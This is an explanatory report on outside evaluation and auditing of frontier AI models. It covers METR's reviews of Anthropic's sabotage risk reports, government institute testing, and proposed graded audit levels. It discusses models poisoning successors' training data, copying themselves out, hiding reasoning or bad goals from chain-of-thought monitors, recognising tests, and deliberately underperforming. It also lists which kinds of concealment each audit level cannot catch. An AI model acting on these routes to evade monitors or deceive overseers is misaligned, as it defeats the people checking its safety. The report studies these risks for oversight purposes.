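# Third-party evaluators, auditors and shared evaluation practice in AI governance

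## What outside evaluators, auditors and convening bodies do

In third-party evaluation of AI, organisations other than the companies that build AI models test those models and check safety claims about them. The companies that build the models, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most of the work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time, because their risks are the newest and least understood.

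Outside evaluation of AI models is a young practice. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the US non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), lists evaluations starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. Since then, developers that wanted outside testing have typically let a few groups use a new model for some days or weeks before release. The developer then summarises the groups' findings in the system card, its report on the tests done on the model.

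In December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Under this timetable, the companies would hire auditors before the control standards are in place. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

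### Evaluation, audit, assurance, certification, accreditation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "verification" as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. It defines "evaluation" as any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it. In everyday use, "evaluation" has the narrower meaning of a scored set of tasks for a model.

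In an audit, someone independent of the developer checks the developer's claims, systems and practices against existing written criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or the developer's own safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold). Testing whether a model can write working malware is an evaluation, while checking whether the developer then took the precautions its framework promises for a model that can is an audit.

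Assurance is how much justified confidence a check gives the people who rely on it. Two auditors can reach the same conclusion but give very different assurance if one trusted the company's figures and the other recomputed them. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of assurance, called AI Assurance Levels.

Certification is an auditor's statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. A familiar example is the Underwriters Laboratories safety mark, which appears on 22 billion products a year. Accreditation is a separate body's recognition that the auditor or test laboratory is itself competent and impartial.

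A simple chain shows who relies on whom:

developer → evaluator → report → reader

A hospital that wants to buy a model cannot test it for deception or for dangerous knowledge of biology, so it relies on an evaluator's report. The report's reliability depends on the evaluator's skill and candour, and the evaluator in turn relies on the developer for access and for truthful answers about how it trained the model. Errors at either stage can reach the hospital. For example, Brundage and colleagues mention providers that swap in a weaker version of a model, without notice, when their servers are overloaded. An evaluator who tested the weaker version would report scores that are too low, and the hospital could not tell. Under an accreditation scheme, someone would check the evaluator's work, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set one up.

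People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything". But Brundage and colleagues count one of METR's later reviews among the first audits of a frontier developer, at the lowest of their four levels.

### Who does the work

Non-profit evaluators do much of the specialised testing. METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on evaluations that examine a model's internals as well as its answers. These organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, and guess that the whole field, including government institutes, employs a few hundred people on frontier AI. METR is funded by donations and takes no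 payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

Some companies sell similar testing. Irregular tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks and how well they withstand attacks themselves. Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break models' safeguards, for instance with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

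Assurance firms such as Schellman come from a different tradition, accountancy and information security. They check whether a company has the procedures it claims to have and follows them, then issue a report or certificate. Two common examples are a SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certification, both of which concern data security. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of audit as mature and widely used, and some leading developers already buy it. But it was not designed for problems specific to AI, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy).

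Government evaluation institutes test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has far fewer resources. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

Convening bodies bring people together to agree on methods and share findings. The Frontier Model Forum is the convening body for AI developers. Eight research and evaluation groups, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Government institutes formed a network in 2024 with ten founding members. It runs joint testing exercises under the name Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

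Standards bodies write the documents that auditors audit against. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 27001, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has publications that include a guide to security testing. The categories overlap, since CAISI, a tester, is part of NIST.

### One engagement, from contract to publication

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own in ways nobody intended and so contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible for the company's deployed models. Anthropic wrote it as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy, and asked METR to review it. METR's *Review of the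 Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has an appendix on how the review went, so this is one of the few engagements that an outsider can follow step by step.

The models at issue were Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic had considered nine routes to disaster, among them a model poisoning the training data of its successors and a model copying itself out of the company. Against all nine it set three general claims:

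- Opus 4 is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning while it does such tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic and METR worked under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could read METR's text before publication, on the informal understanding that it would check for leaked secrets and not judge the conclusions. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR its draft, with the planned redactions marked. The team also received a critique by Anthropic's stress-testing group, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

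METR then wrote down the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. For example, METR assumed that nobody had trained the model to conceal a relevant ability, that the reasoning text it had seen was the model's actual output and not a summary, and that Anthropic knew of nothing else a researcher would consider essential. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat, and METR was free to approach other staff too. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with Anthropic's answers.

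The most useful result of the exercise came from a follow-up question. Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. If training penalises bad intentions in that text, the text may look clean while the behaviour stays the same. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It is hard to see how METR could have settled this by querying the model instead of asking the people who trained it.

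METR agreed with the main conclusion that catastrophic sabotage risk from the two models was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published review listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had rewritten the relevant passages in between. METR's most serious remaining doubt was that a model might pursue a bad goal "instinctually", without spelling it out in its reasoning, in which case monitors would miss it. METR also thought Anthropic had understated how far evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, might distort the results. It found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. Anthropic published the report on 28 October with a link to the review and made no further changes to the report.

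METR's review had several limits. Anthropic supplied estimates of how much more "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These estimates helped to rule out a hidden jump in ability, but METR had no way to verify them. A single interview is thin support for a long list of answers, and readers cannot judge the answers because METR is not allowed to publish them. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of bad model behaviour, but dropped the idea after it and Anthropic's researchers concluded that the examples were a poor match. The models were already in public use, so METR's verdict could not delay their release.

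### The reviews of 2026

METR has repeated the exercise several times since and has become harder to satisfy. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives the reasons for that caution. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could soon do so. Three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and that a small staff survey was a poor way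 to catch a new capability anyway. METR also marked its view as "Uncertain" on the claim that the model could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on the automation of AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report, so it published its original review alongside an update that anticipated the changes. In the autumn, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

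METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion study to that review, examines how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. It is the deepest look inside one company that METR has described so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

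Two lighter engagements ran in the same months. METR (2026) made a quick assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, commented on one part of the August report. One evaluator and one developer thus worked on quite different terms within a single year:

| Engagement | Evidence METR had | Anthropic's rights over the text |
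|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, 10 business days of access to the model | Review and editing; METR signed off the final text |
| Misalignment section, October | The internal risk report alone | Redaction and veto; Anthropic used neither |
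| Research acceleration, November | 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff surveys, about 15 interviews | Redaction, which METR could disclose; Anthropic used it heavily |

### The state of practice in January 2026, and since

These reviews are at the upper end of outside testing. Brundage and colleagues survey the more ordinary kind, drawing on published work where it exists and on their own experience where it does not. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so part of the survey is testimony from people who would like more access than they get. It is still the fullest account of a field whose contracts are mostly secret.

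Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers. Developers granted this access at their discretion, rarely more than a few weeks before launch. Brundage and colleagues also list practical problems, including severe limits on the number of queries, software faults that show up only hours into a test, and models that change halfway through. METR had far more access in its 2026 work, but it is much less clear whether other evaluators have had the same.

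Evaluations were less rigorous mainly because evaluators lacked time. They had weeks, and often only days, whereas aviation certification takes months. They also had a fraction of the developers' staff and computing power, and they seldom stated what would count as a pass or a fail. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, depends heavily on the testers' skill, and a model may behave worse than anything they find. The table includes one evaluation from 2026 that spent 11 weeks on a single question and another that spent 10 business days on a whole new model.

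Reporting was sparse and uneven. Some system cards, particularly Google DeepMind's, mentioned outside testers without naming them, and many left out the methods. Standardisation had barely begun, since each developer negotiated a separate confidential contract with each evaluator. METR now opens its reviews by stating what it saw and what the developer could remove. This helps readers, but the terms still change from one engagement to the next, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected them to change again for future work with Anthropic.

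Evaluators hardly ever monitored AI systems continuously. They tested a system at one point in time, and developers kept updating it afterward without calling them back. The closest remedy so far is to repeat evaluations every few months, which still falls far short of continuous monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI that developers use internally, and METR tentatively planned a similar round for late 2026.

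The same exercise is also relevant to the scope of outside assessment, which is perhaps where practice has changed most. In January, Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders assessed models but seldom the companies that develop them, and they knew of no explicit outside assessment of any developer's safety culture. METR has since examined how companies use AI internally and how fast their research is progressing, but safety culture remains largely unexamined.

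Testing was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's exercise in early 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits and OpenAI with strong external testing. The December agreement would add Nvidia and SpaceX, if the companies keep to it.

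Independence was the weakest point, and the one that depends least on technique. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model, and in January only the developer's goodwill prevented this. METR reported more editorial independence in its four-company exercise than in any earlier outside evaluation. Yet in October Anthropic still held a veto over a METR review. To its credit, Anthropic did not use the veto and has let unfavourable findings through, but the arrangement remains as fragile as before.

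### Four positions and five questions

Most people in this debate want someone other than the developer to check its work, but they disagree about who should do it and on whose authority. Supporters of voluntary cooperation want developers and evaluators to agree on access and methods between themselves, because the science is young and companies share information most readily with people they trust. Brundage and colleagues argue that independent firms and non-profits should carry out audits, with a public body holding them to a standard. Others want the law to require audits and government institutes to test models directly, since a developer can leave a voluntary arrangement as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Advocates of open scrutiny prefer to rely on researchers, journalists and users whom no developer has chosen, and warn that a commissioned audit can give a company credibility it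 has not earned.

Five questions divide them:

- How much access do evaluators need, and can developers give it safely?
- Are evaluation methods ready for common standards?
- Can evaluators be independent of the developers that pay them, and what does accreditation add?
- Does shared practice reach every developer and every kind of harm?
- Do voluntary arrangements hold once they become costly?

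## The case for voluntary cooperation between developers and evaluators

Under voluntary cooperation, developers choose their own outside testers and settle the terms with them by contract.

Voluntary cooperation is also the current US administration's policy. When six developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He doubted that outsiders could do the job, saying, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, made the economic case, calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" (CGTN, 2026).

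Developers make a stronger, more technical case. They can point to flaws that outsiders found and the developers then fixed, without any law requiring it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's account

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes how the Forum's members use outside testers. It gives three purposes for this work: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

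In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's own work. The simplest way is to rerun a test, usually one with a surprising result or a score close to a danger threshold. An assessor can also review the method, for example by asking whether a test about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. A "holistic review" follows the developer's whole argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe, looking for gaps such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports are mostly of this kind. These techniques catch different errors. Rerunning a test can expose a scoring bug that nobody would notice in the documents, but it cannot show that the test measures the wrong thing.

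To test robustness, outsiders use their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum cites METR's tasks for autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's tests for scheming as examples, and also includes attempts to break a model's safeguards. Agreement between teams that used different methods is better evidence than a repeat of the same test. The Forum also allows company staff to do some of this work if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests, which is a looser use of "third-party" than usual.

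Supplementation means bringing in skills or labour that the developer lacks. A biosecurity specialist might design a test for the developer's own use. This is valuable, but it doesn't give the public a second opinion, because the specialist is helping with the developer's assessment, not checking it. A reader who sees "external experts" in a system card needs to know which of these the experts did.

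The Forum does not recommend outside assessment for every release. It considers it most valuable in these cases:

- The model is near or past a capability threshold in the developer's safety framework.
- The developer is using a new kind of safeguard.
- The subject is so specialised, or so highly classified, that the developer lacks the data or expertise to test it.

The Forum thinks a narrow check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far below the thresholds. But the developer judges that distance largely from its own tests. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer may not bring in the outside evaluators who could have found the error.

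The Forum says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes and governance, mainly because internal teams know the system and how they developed it. It adds that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, that their methods differ too much for easy comparison, and that a full replication is expensive and may require technology the developer cannot safely share. It therefore wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after proving that they can protect it. These are reasonable grounds for keeping internal testing, but they do not show how much outside testing should be added. The Forum's report does not cover audits of companies or checks of legal compliance.

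### OpenAI's three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published in November of that year, shows how one developer puts this into practice.

The most familiar form of cooperation is independent evaluation, in which outside teams use their own tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, including SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test and METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. Testers in biology and cybersecurity received versions of the model with and without safeguards. Several other groups could read its chain of thought to look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. The longest continuous access for any outside group was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety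 Testing* (2025). OpenAI says that outside assessments inform its release decisions, but it names no change to GPT-5 that came from these evaluations.

OpenAI used methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and train further. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI retrained the model itself to see whether a malicious user could bring it to the "High" level of biological or hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that retraining, so OpenAI asked assessors to examine its methods and results instead. They made recommendations over several weeks, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The resulting revision to the final retraining process is the clearest change in OpenAI's account, although it affected the test rather than the model or its safeguards.

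In the third form, expert probing, specialists test a model on problems from their own field. OpenAI gave a panel a "helpful-only" model, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. The panel invented biological scenarios and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice, compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI used the results in its decisions to release GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, but again it reports no specific change.

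OpenAI was also unusually open about its terms. It offers to pay all its assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the findings. All assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it released are stricter than that description suggests, because they treat anything an assessor discovers with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information and require written approval before publication. Under those terms, an assessor who found a serious flaw before a release could not tell the public without OpenAI's consent.

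### Work with government institutes

The best evidence that voluntary testing improves safeguards comes from work with governments. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

The UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May to August 2025, the institute tested safeguards against biological misuse, in roughly weekly contact with OpenAI's engineers. It could use unreleased prototypes, read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and have individual safeguards switched off to test the others separately. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by repairing software, changing how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its classifiers,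 the models that flag harmful content. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work of this kind is more useful than a single test before release.

Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company says it gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect attempts to get around Claude's safeguards, along with design documents, lists of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. When the testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, Anthropic redesigned the safeguard's architecture instead of fixing only that vulnerability, a bigger change than any in OpenAI's November account.

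Anthropic has also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The classifier already runs on Claude's traffic. Anthropic says in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it will share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers can copy it. Anthropic presents the project as proof that companies can take useful steps now by combining their technical skill with knowledge that only a government has.

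Most of what the public knows about these results comes from the companies. NIST confirms that the work led to concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the two companies' posts. Still, the companies' claims are specific, and the institutes could have contradicted them.

### Google DeepMind's arrangements

Google DeepMind has let the UK AISI test its most capable models since November 2023. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) reports that the company extended the arrangement to joint research, including ways to monitor a model's chain of thought. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises the institute "priority technical access" to frontier models. Isaac and Larter also name Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as private testers.

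In August 2026 Google tried to reduce the trust that cooperation with evaluators requires. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a secure computing environment that hid the model's weights from the evaluators and their questions from Google. Partners in the pilot included Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium.

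Google, however, has kept discretion over when to involve outside evaluators. Google DeepMind says its safety framework involves external parties "where required or appropriate", and in a 2025 report to the OECD, Google wrote that it "may use" outside evaluators if it needs another signal about how close a model is to a threshold.

### Four arguments and what they assume

**Methods change faster than law.** Google DeepMind published four versions of its safety framework between May 2024 and April 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that an earlier congressional report's ideas for legislation had been "rendered obsolete", partly by technical progress, Duball reports. If Congress had written the tests of 2024 into law, evaluators might now be spending the few days they get with each model on tests that every model passes.

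A law could require independent testing and let an expert body update the methods, but this argument assumes that the law itself would have to specify the tests. It also assumes that developers use their freedom to improve their policies, when they can also use it to weaken them. In July 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse a retreat from its earlier commitments on pausing development.

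Developers know their systems best, including what went into the training data, what went wrong in earlier versions and which results looked odd. An outsider with three weeks of access cannot reconstruct all that, and the gpt-oss case shows that some experiments are impractical for anyone but a large developer.

This is a convincing reason for developers to test their own models first, but a weaker reason to let them decide who checks the results, because people who know how they built a system do not necessarily know how it fails. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of its own training. The argument also depends on employees' knowledge reaching executives and changing their decisions. Duball, citing *The New York Times*, writes that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff raised about model cybersecurity months before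 the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

**Trust can give evaluators more access than legal compulsion.** A company will show its weaknesses more readily to someone it expects to help fix them than to someone who may fine it. Under a legal duty, its lawyers might hand over only what the law names. The UK AISI's access to OpenAI's prototypes and monitors supports this, as does the draft internal review that Anthropic gave METR. Trust can also lead developers to accept less control over what evaluators publish. The four companies in METR's early 2026 pilot had no right to approve its industry-wide report, although METR cautions that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

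These cases show that developers can give evaluators deep access voluntarily, but not that legal duties would reduce that access. Bank examiners have a legal right to read confidential loan files, and banks still talk to them. The developers may also have given CAISI and the UK AISI access for reasons largely unrelated to its being voluntary, such as the institutes' national security expertise or a wish to make regulation look unnecessary. If so, a small private evaluator could not expect the same access.

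**Early norms can later become rules.** On this view, developers and evaluators find out what works, and legislators then write it into law. Rugaber and colleagues quote the 2026 accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies that made similar pledges that year intended them to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

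OpenAI has the most developed version of this argument. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's work with CAISI and the UK AISI as a foundation for practices that others can standardise. OpenAI has published a playbook for third-party evaluations and helped to found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. It also wants testing to move beyond a purely voluntary system. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, through a stronger CAISI, and for Congress to build on laws several states have already passed.

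Supporters of voluntary cooperation disagree about where it should lead. OpenAI treats it as a step towards a national regime, while Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. The argument that early norms can shape later rules works only if someone eventually writes those rules and the norms are worth copying by then. Developers have an interest in norms they already meet, such as a right to approve what their evaluators publish, and a legislator who copied current practice would include that right.

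## The case for a supervised profession of private auditors

Private auditors, rather than government, could test AI systems on terms that developers don't set, while a public body licenses the auditors, inspects their work and expels those who do it badly. Financial auditing in the United States already works this way. Accounting firms audit listed companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, supervises the firms.

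Miles Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for applying this model to frontier AI. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors come from universities, think tanks, evaluators and companies. They include people from Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed AI auditors, and from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells certification and insurance. Both organisations would benefit if legislators followed the paper's advice, though not every author endorses every claim in it.

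### Private auditors under public oversight

One argument for private auditors is that most governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand frontier models, and adapt more slowly than the companies they would be auditing. The UK AISI is a counterexample, with more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research have employees combined, but CAISI is much smaller and few other governments have tried. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid concentrating power. Governments already regulate AI and make national security policy about it, so a separate profession would give part of the oversight to people outside government.

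They don't trust a purely private market either. They expect audits to turn into "compliance theater" unless a public authority sets minimum requirements and punishes negligent work.

Some of the benefits proponents hope for are commercial. Buyers could share one audit report, much as cloud customers rely on standard security reports. Audits would also help careful developers compete with careless ones, who can now call their models safe without paying for the work needed to make them so.

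The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not cover slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills that people no longer use.

### Why audit the whole company

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still misjudge the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor examines one part and treats the result as if it held for the whole, and they describe four ways this happens.

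Portfolio blindness comes from testing only the most visible system. Besides its public chatbot, a developer may have research models, preview versions for partners and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor could correctly find that the chatbot is well controlled while nobody examines an internal coding agent that has fewer restrictions and can reach the company's servers.

Configuration drift occurs when the system around a model changes but the model itself does not. Suppose an auditor tests a model that has no web access and a strict filter on questions about pathogens. A month later, the developer adds a search tool and loosens the filter because it was blocking too many biology students. The audit no longer describes the product people are using.

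A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse when a user asks it in a chat to attack a network. But if a program breaks the attack into twenty innocent-looking steps and gives the model the tools to carry them out, the model may complete it without receiving any request it would refuse. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities.

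Finally, a company may protect one part of its system well and another badly. It might watch its public service closely for abuse but keep the model's weights on a poorly defended server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters the auditor tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

To avoid these errors, they want a lead auditor to consider a company's models, the software around them, its computing hardware and its governance together. Hardware matters because an unexplained block of computing time may come from a model that nobody has mentioned. Governance covers who makes safety decisions, on what evidence and under what pressure.

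I find little to dispute in the diagnosis, but the remedy is unfinished.

No agreed method yet exists for combining a red-team result, an inventory of chips and forty interviews into one judgement about a company. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "organizational safety and security case", a structured argument that ties such evidence together, but they present it as a subject for research.

### Four levels of assurance

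An auditor with three weeks cannot check a whole company, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how confident the auditor can be in the findings. The grade describes the strength of the auditor's evidence rather than the company's conduct, so an auditor working at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
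|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Typically a few weeks | Months at least | Ongoing, over several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several model versions, chains of thought, some internal information | Grey-box access, sample logs, computing records, safety documents, staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | All of AAL-3, plus training data and short-notice visits to sites |
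| Methods | Private tests, limited red-teaming, document review, a few interviews | Repeating a sample of internal tests, targeted red-teaming, comparing decisions with policy | Automated monitoring of models and computing use, review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams, hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs |
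| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves collusion | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supply chains |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
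| Feasible, as forecast in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The most important step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The auditor mostly drops that assumption at AAL-3 and drops it almost entirely at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues borrow the standard of proof for AAL-4 from arms control, and they think governments might need that level to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

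For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Even AAL-2 would leave the public exposed to a company that deliberately hides something.

### The forecasts and what had happened by December 2026

AAL-1 work has become fairly regular, at least between METR and Anthropic. METR's quick assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September fits that level reasonably well.

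The forecast date for AAL-2 looks too early. METR's 11-week study of research acceleration at Anthropic comes closest to an AAL-2 audit, but it concentrated on that one question. Such an audit would also repeat a sample of the company's safety tests and check whether its release decisions followed its policies. Brundage and colleagues expected accredited organisations to do this work. California has passed a law on designating such organisations and has given its officials until 2028 to write the criteria.

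Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 would require much faster progress. The hardest problem is completeness, which means the auditor has to know that the company has left out nothing important. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a developer could train a model that appears in no document. One proposed answer is compute accounting, in which the auditor establishes how much computing power the company has and matches it to known jobs. Any unexplained remainder limits how large a hidden training run could be. METR could not check even Anthropic's compute estimates for Opus 4.

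Continuous monitoring is the other large obstacle, and cryptography may eventually help with it. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its system, which would no longer match if the system were changed. It could then use a "zero-knowledge proof" to show that the system has a certain property without revealing anything else about it. These proofs still need too much computation to be practical at scale. A simpler option is to place auditors inside the company permanently, as US regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks.

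The scale is already useful for judging lower-level work. The six companies in the December agreement with the White House could all hire auditors as promised and still get very different levels of assurance. An auditor who spends three weeks on documents the company chose provides AAL-1 assurance at best, whatever the parties call it in the contract.

### Supervising the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors or revoke their credentials. Government would approve its standards, but as a private body it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete for staff with the industry it oversees. Several governments could appoint and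 remove members of its board, to make it harder for one country to capture.

The profession's standards would have to last while test methods changed. Brundage and colleagues would therefore fix the goals of an audit and let auditors revise the procedures. They also want audit conclusions to expire. Each certificate would state the model version, safety settings and type of deployment it covers. A material change to any of these would suspend or downgrade the certificate until an auditor had reviewed the system again. This addresses configuration drift, although nobody has settled how large a change must be to count as material.

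More fundamentally, an auditor needs a standard to audit against, but current laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy without saying much about what it must contain. A company with a vague policy could pass an audit that a company with a demanding one would fail. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention one proposal, in which governments set a maximum level of risk and private bodies work out how to stay below it, but do not commit to a solution.

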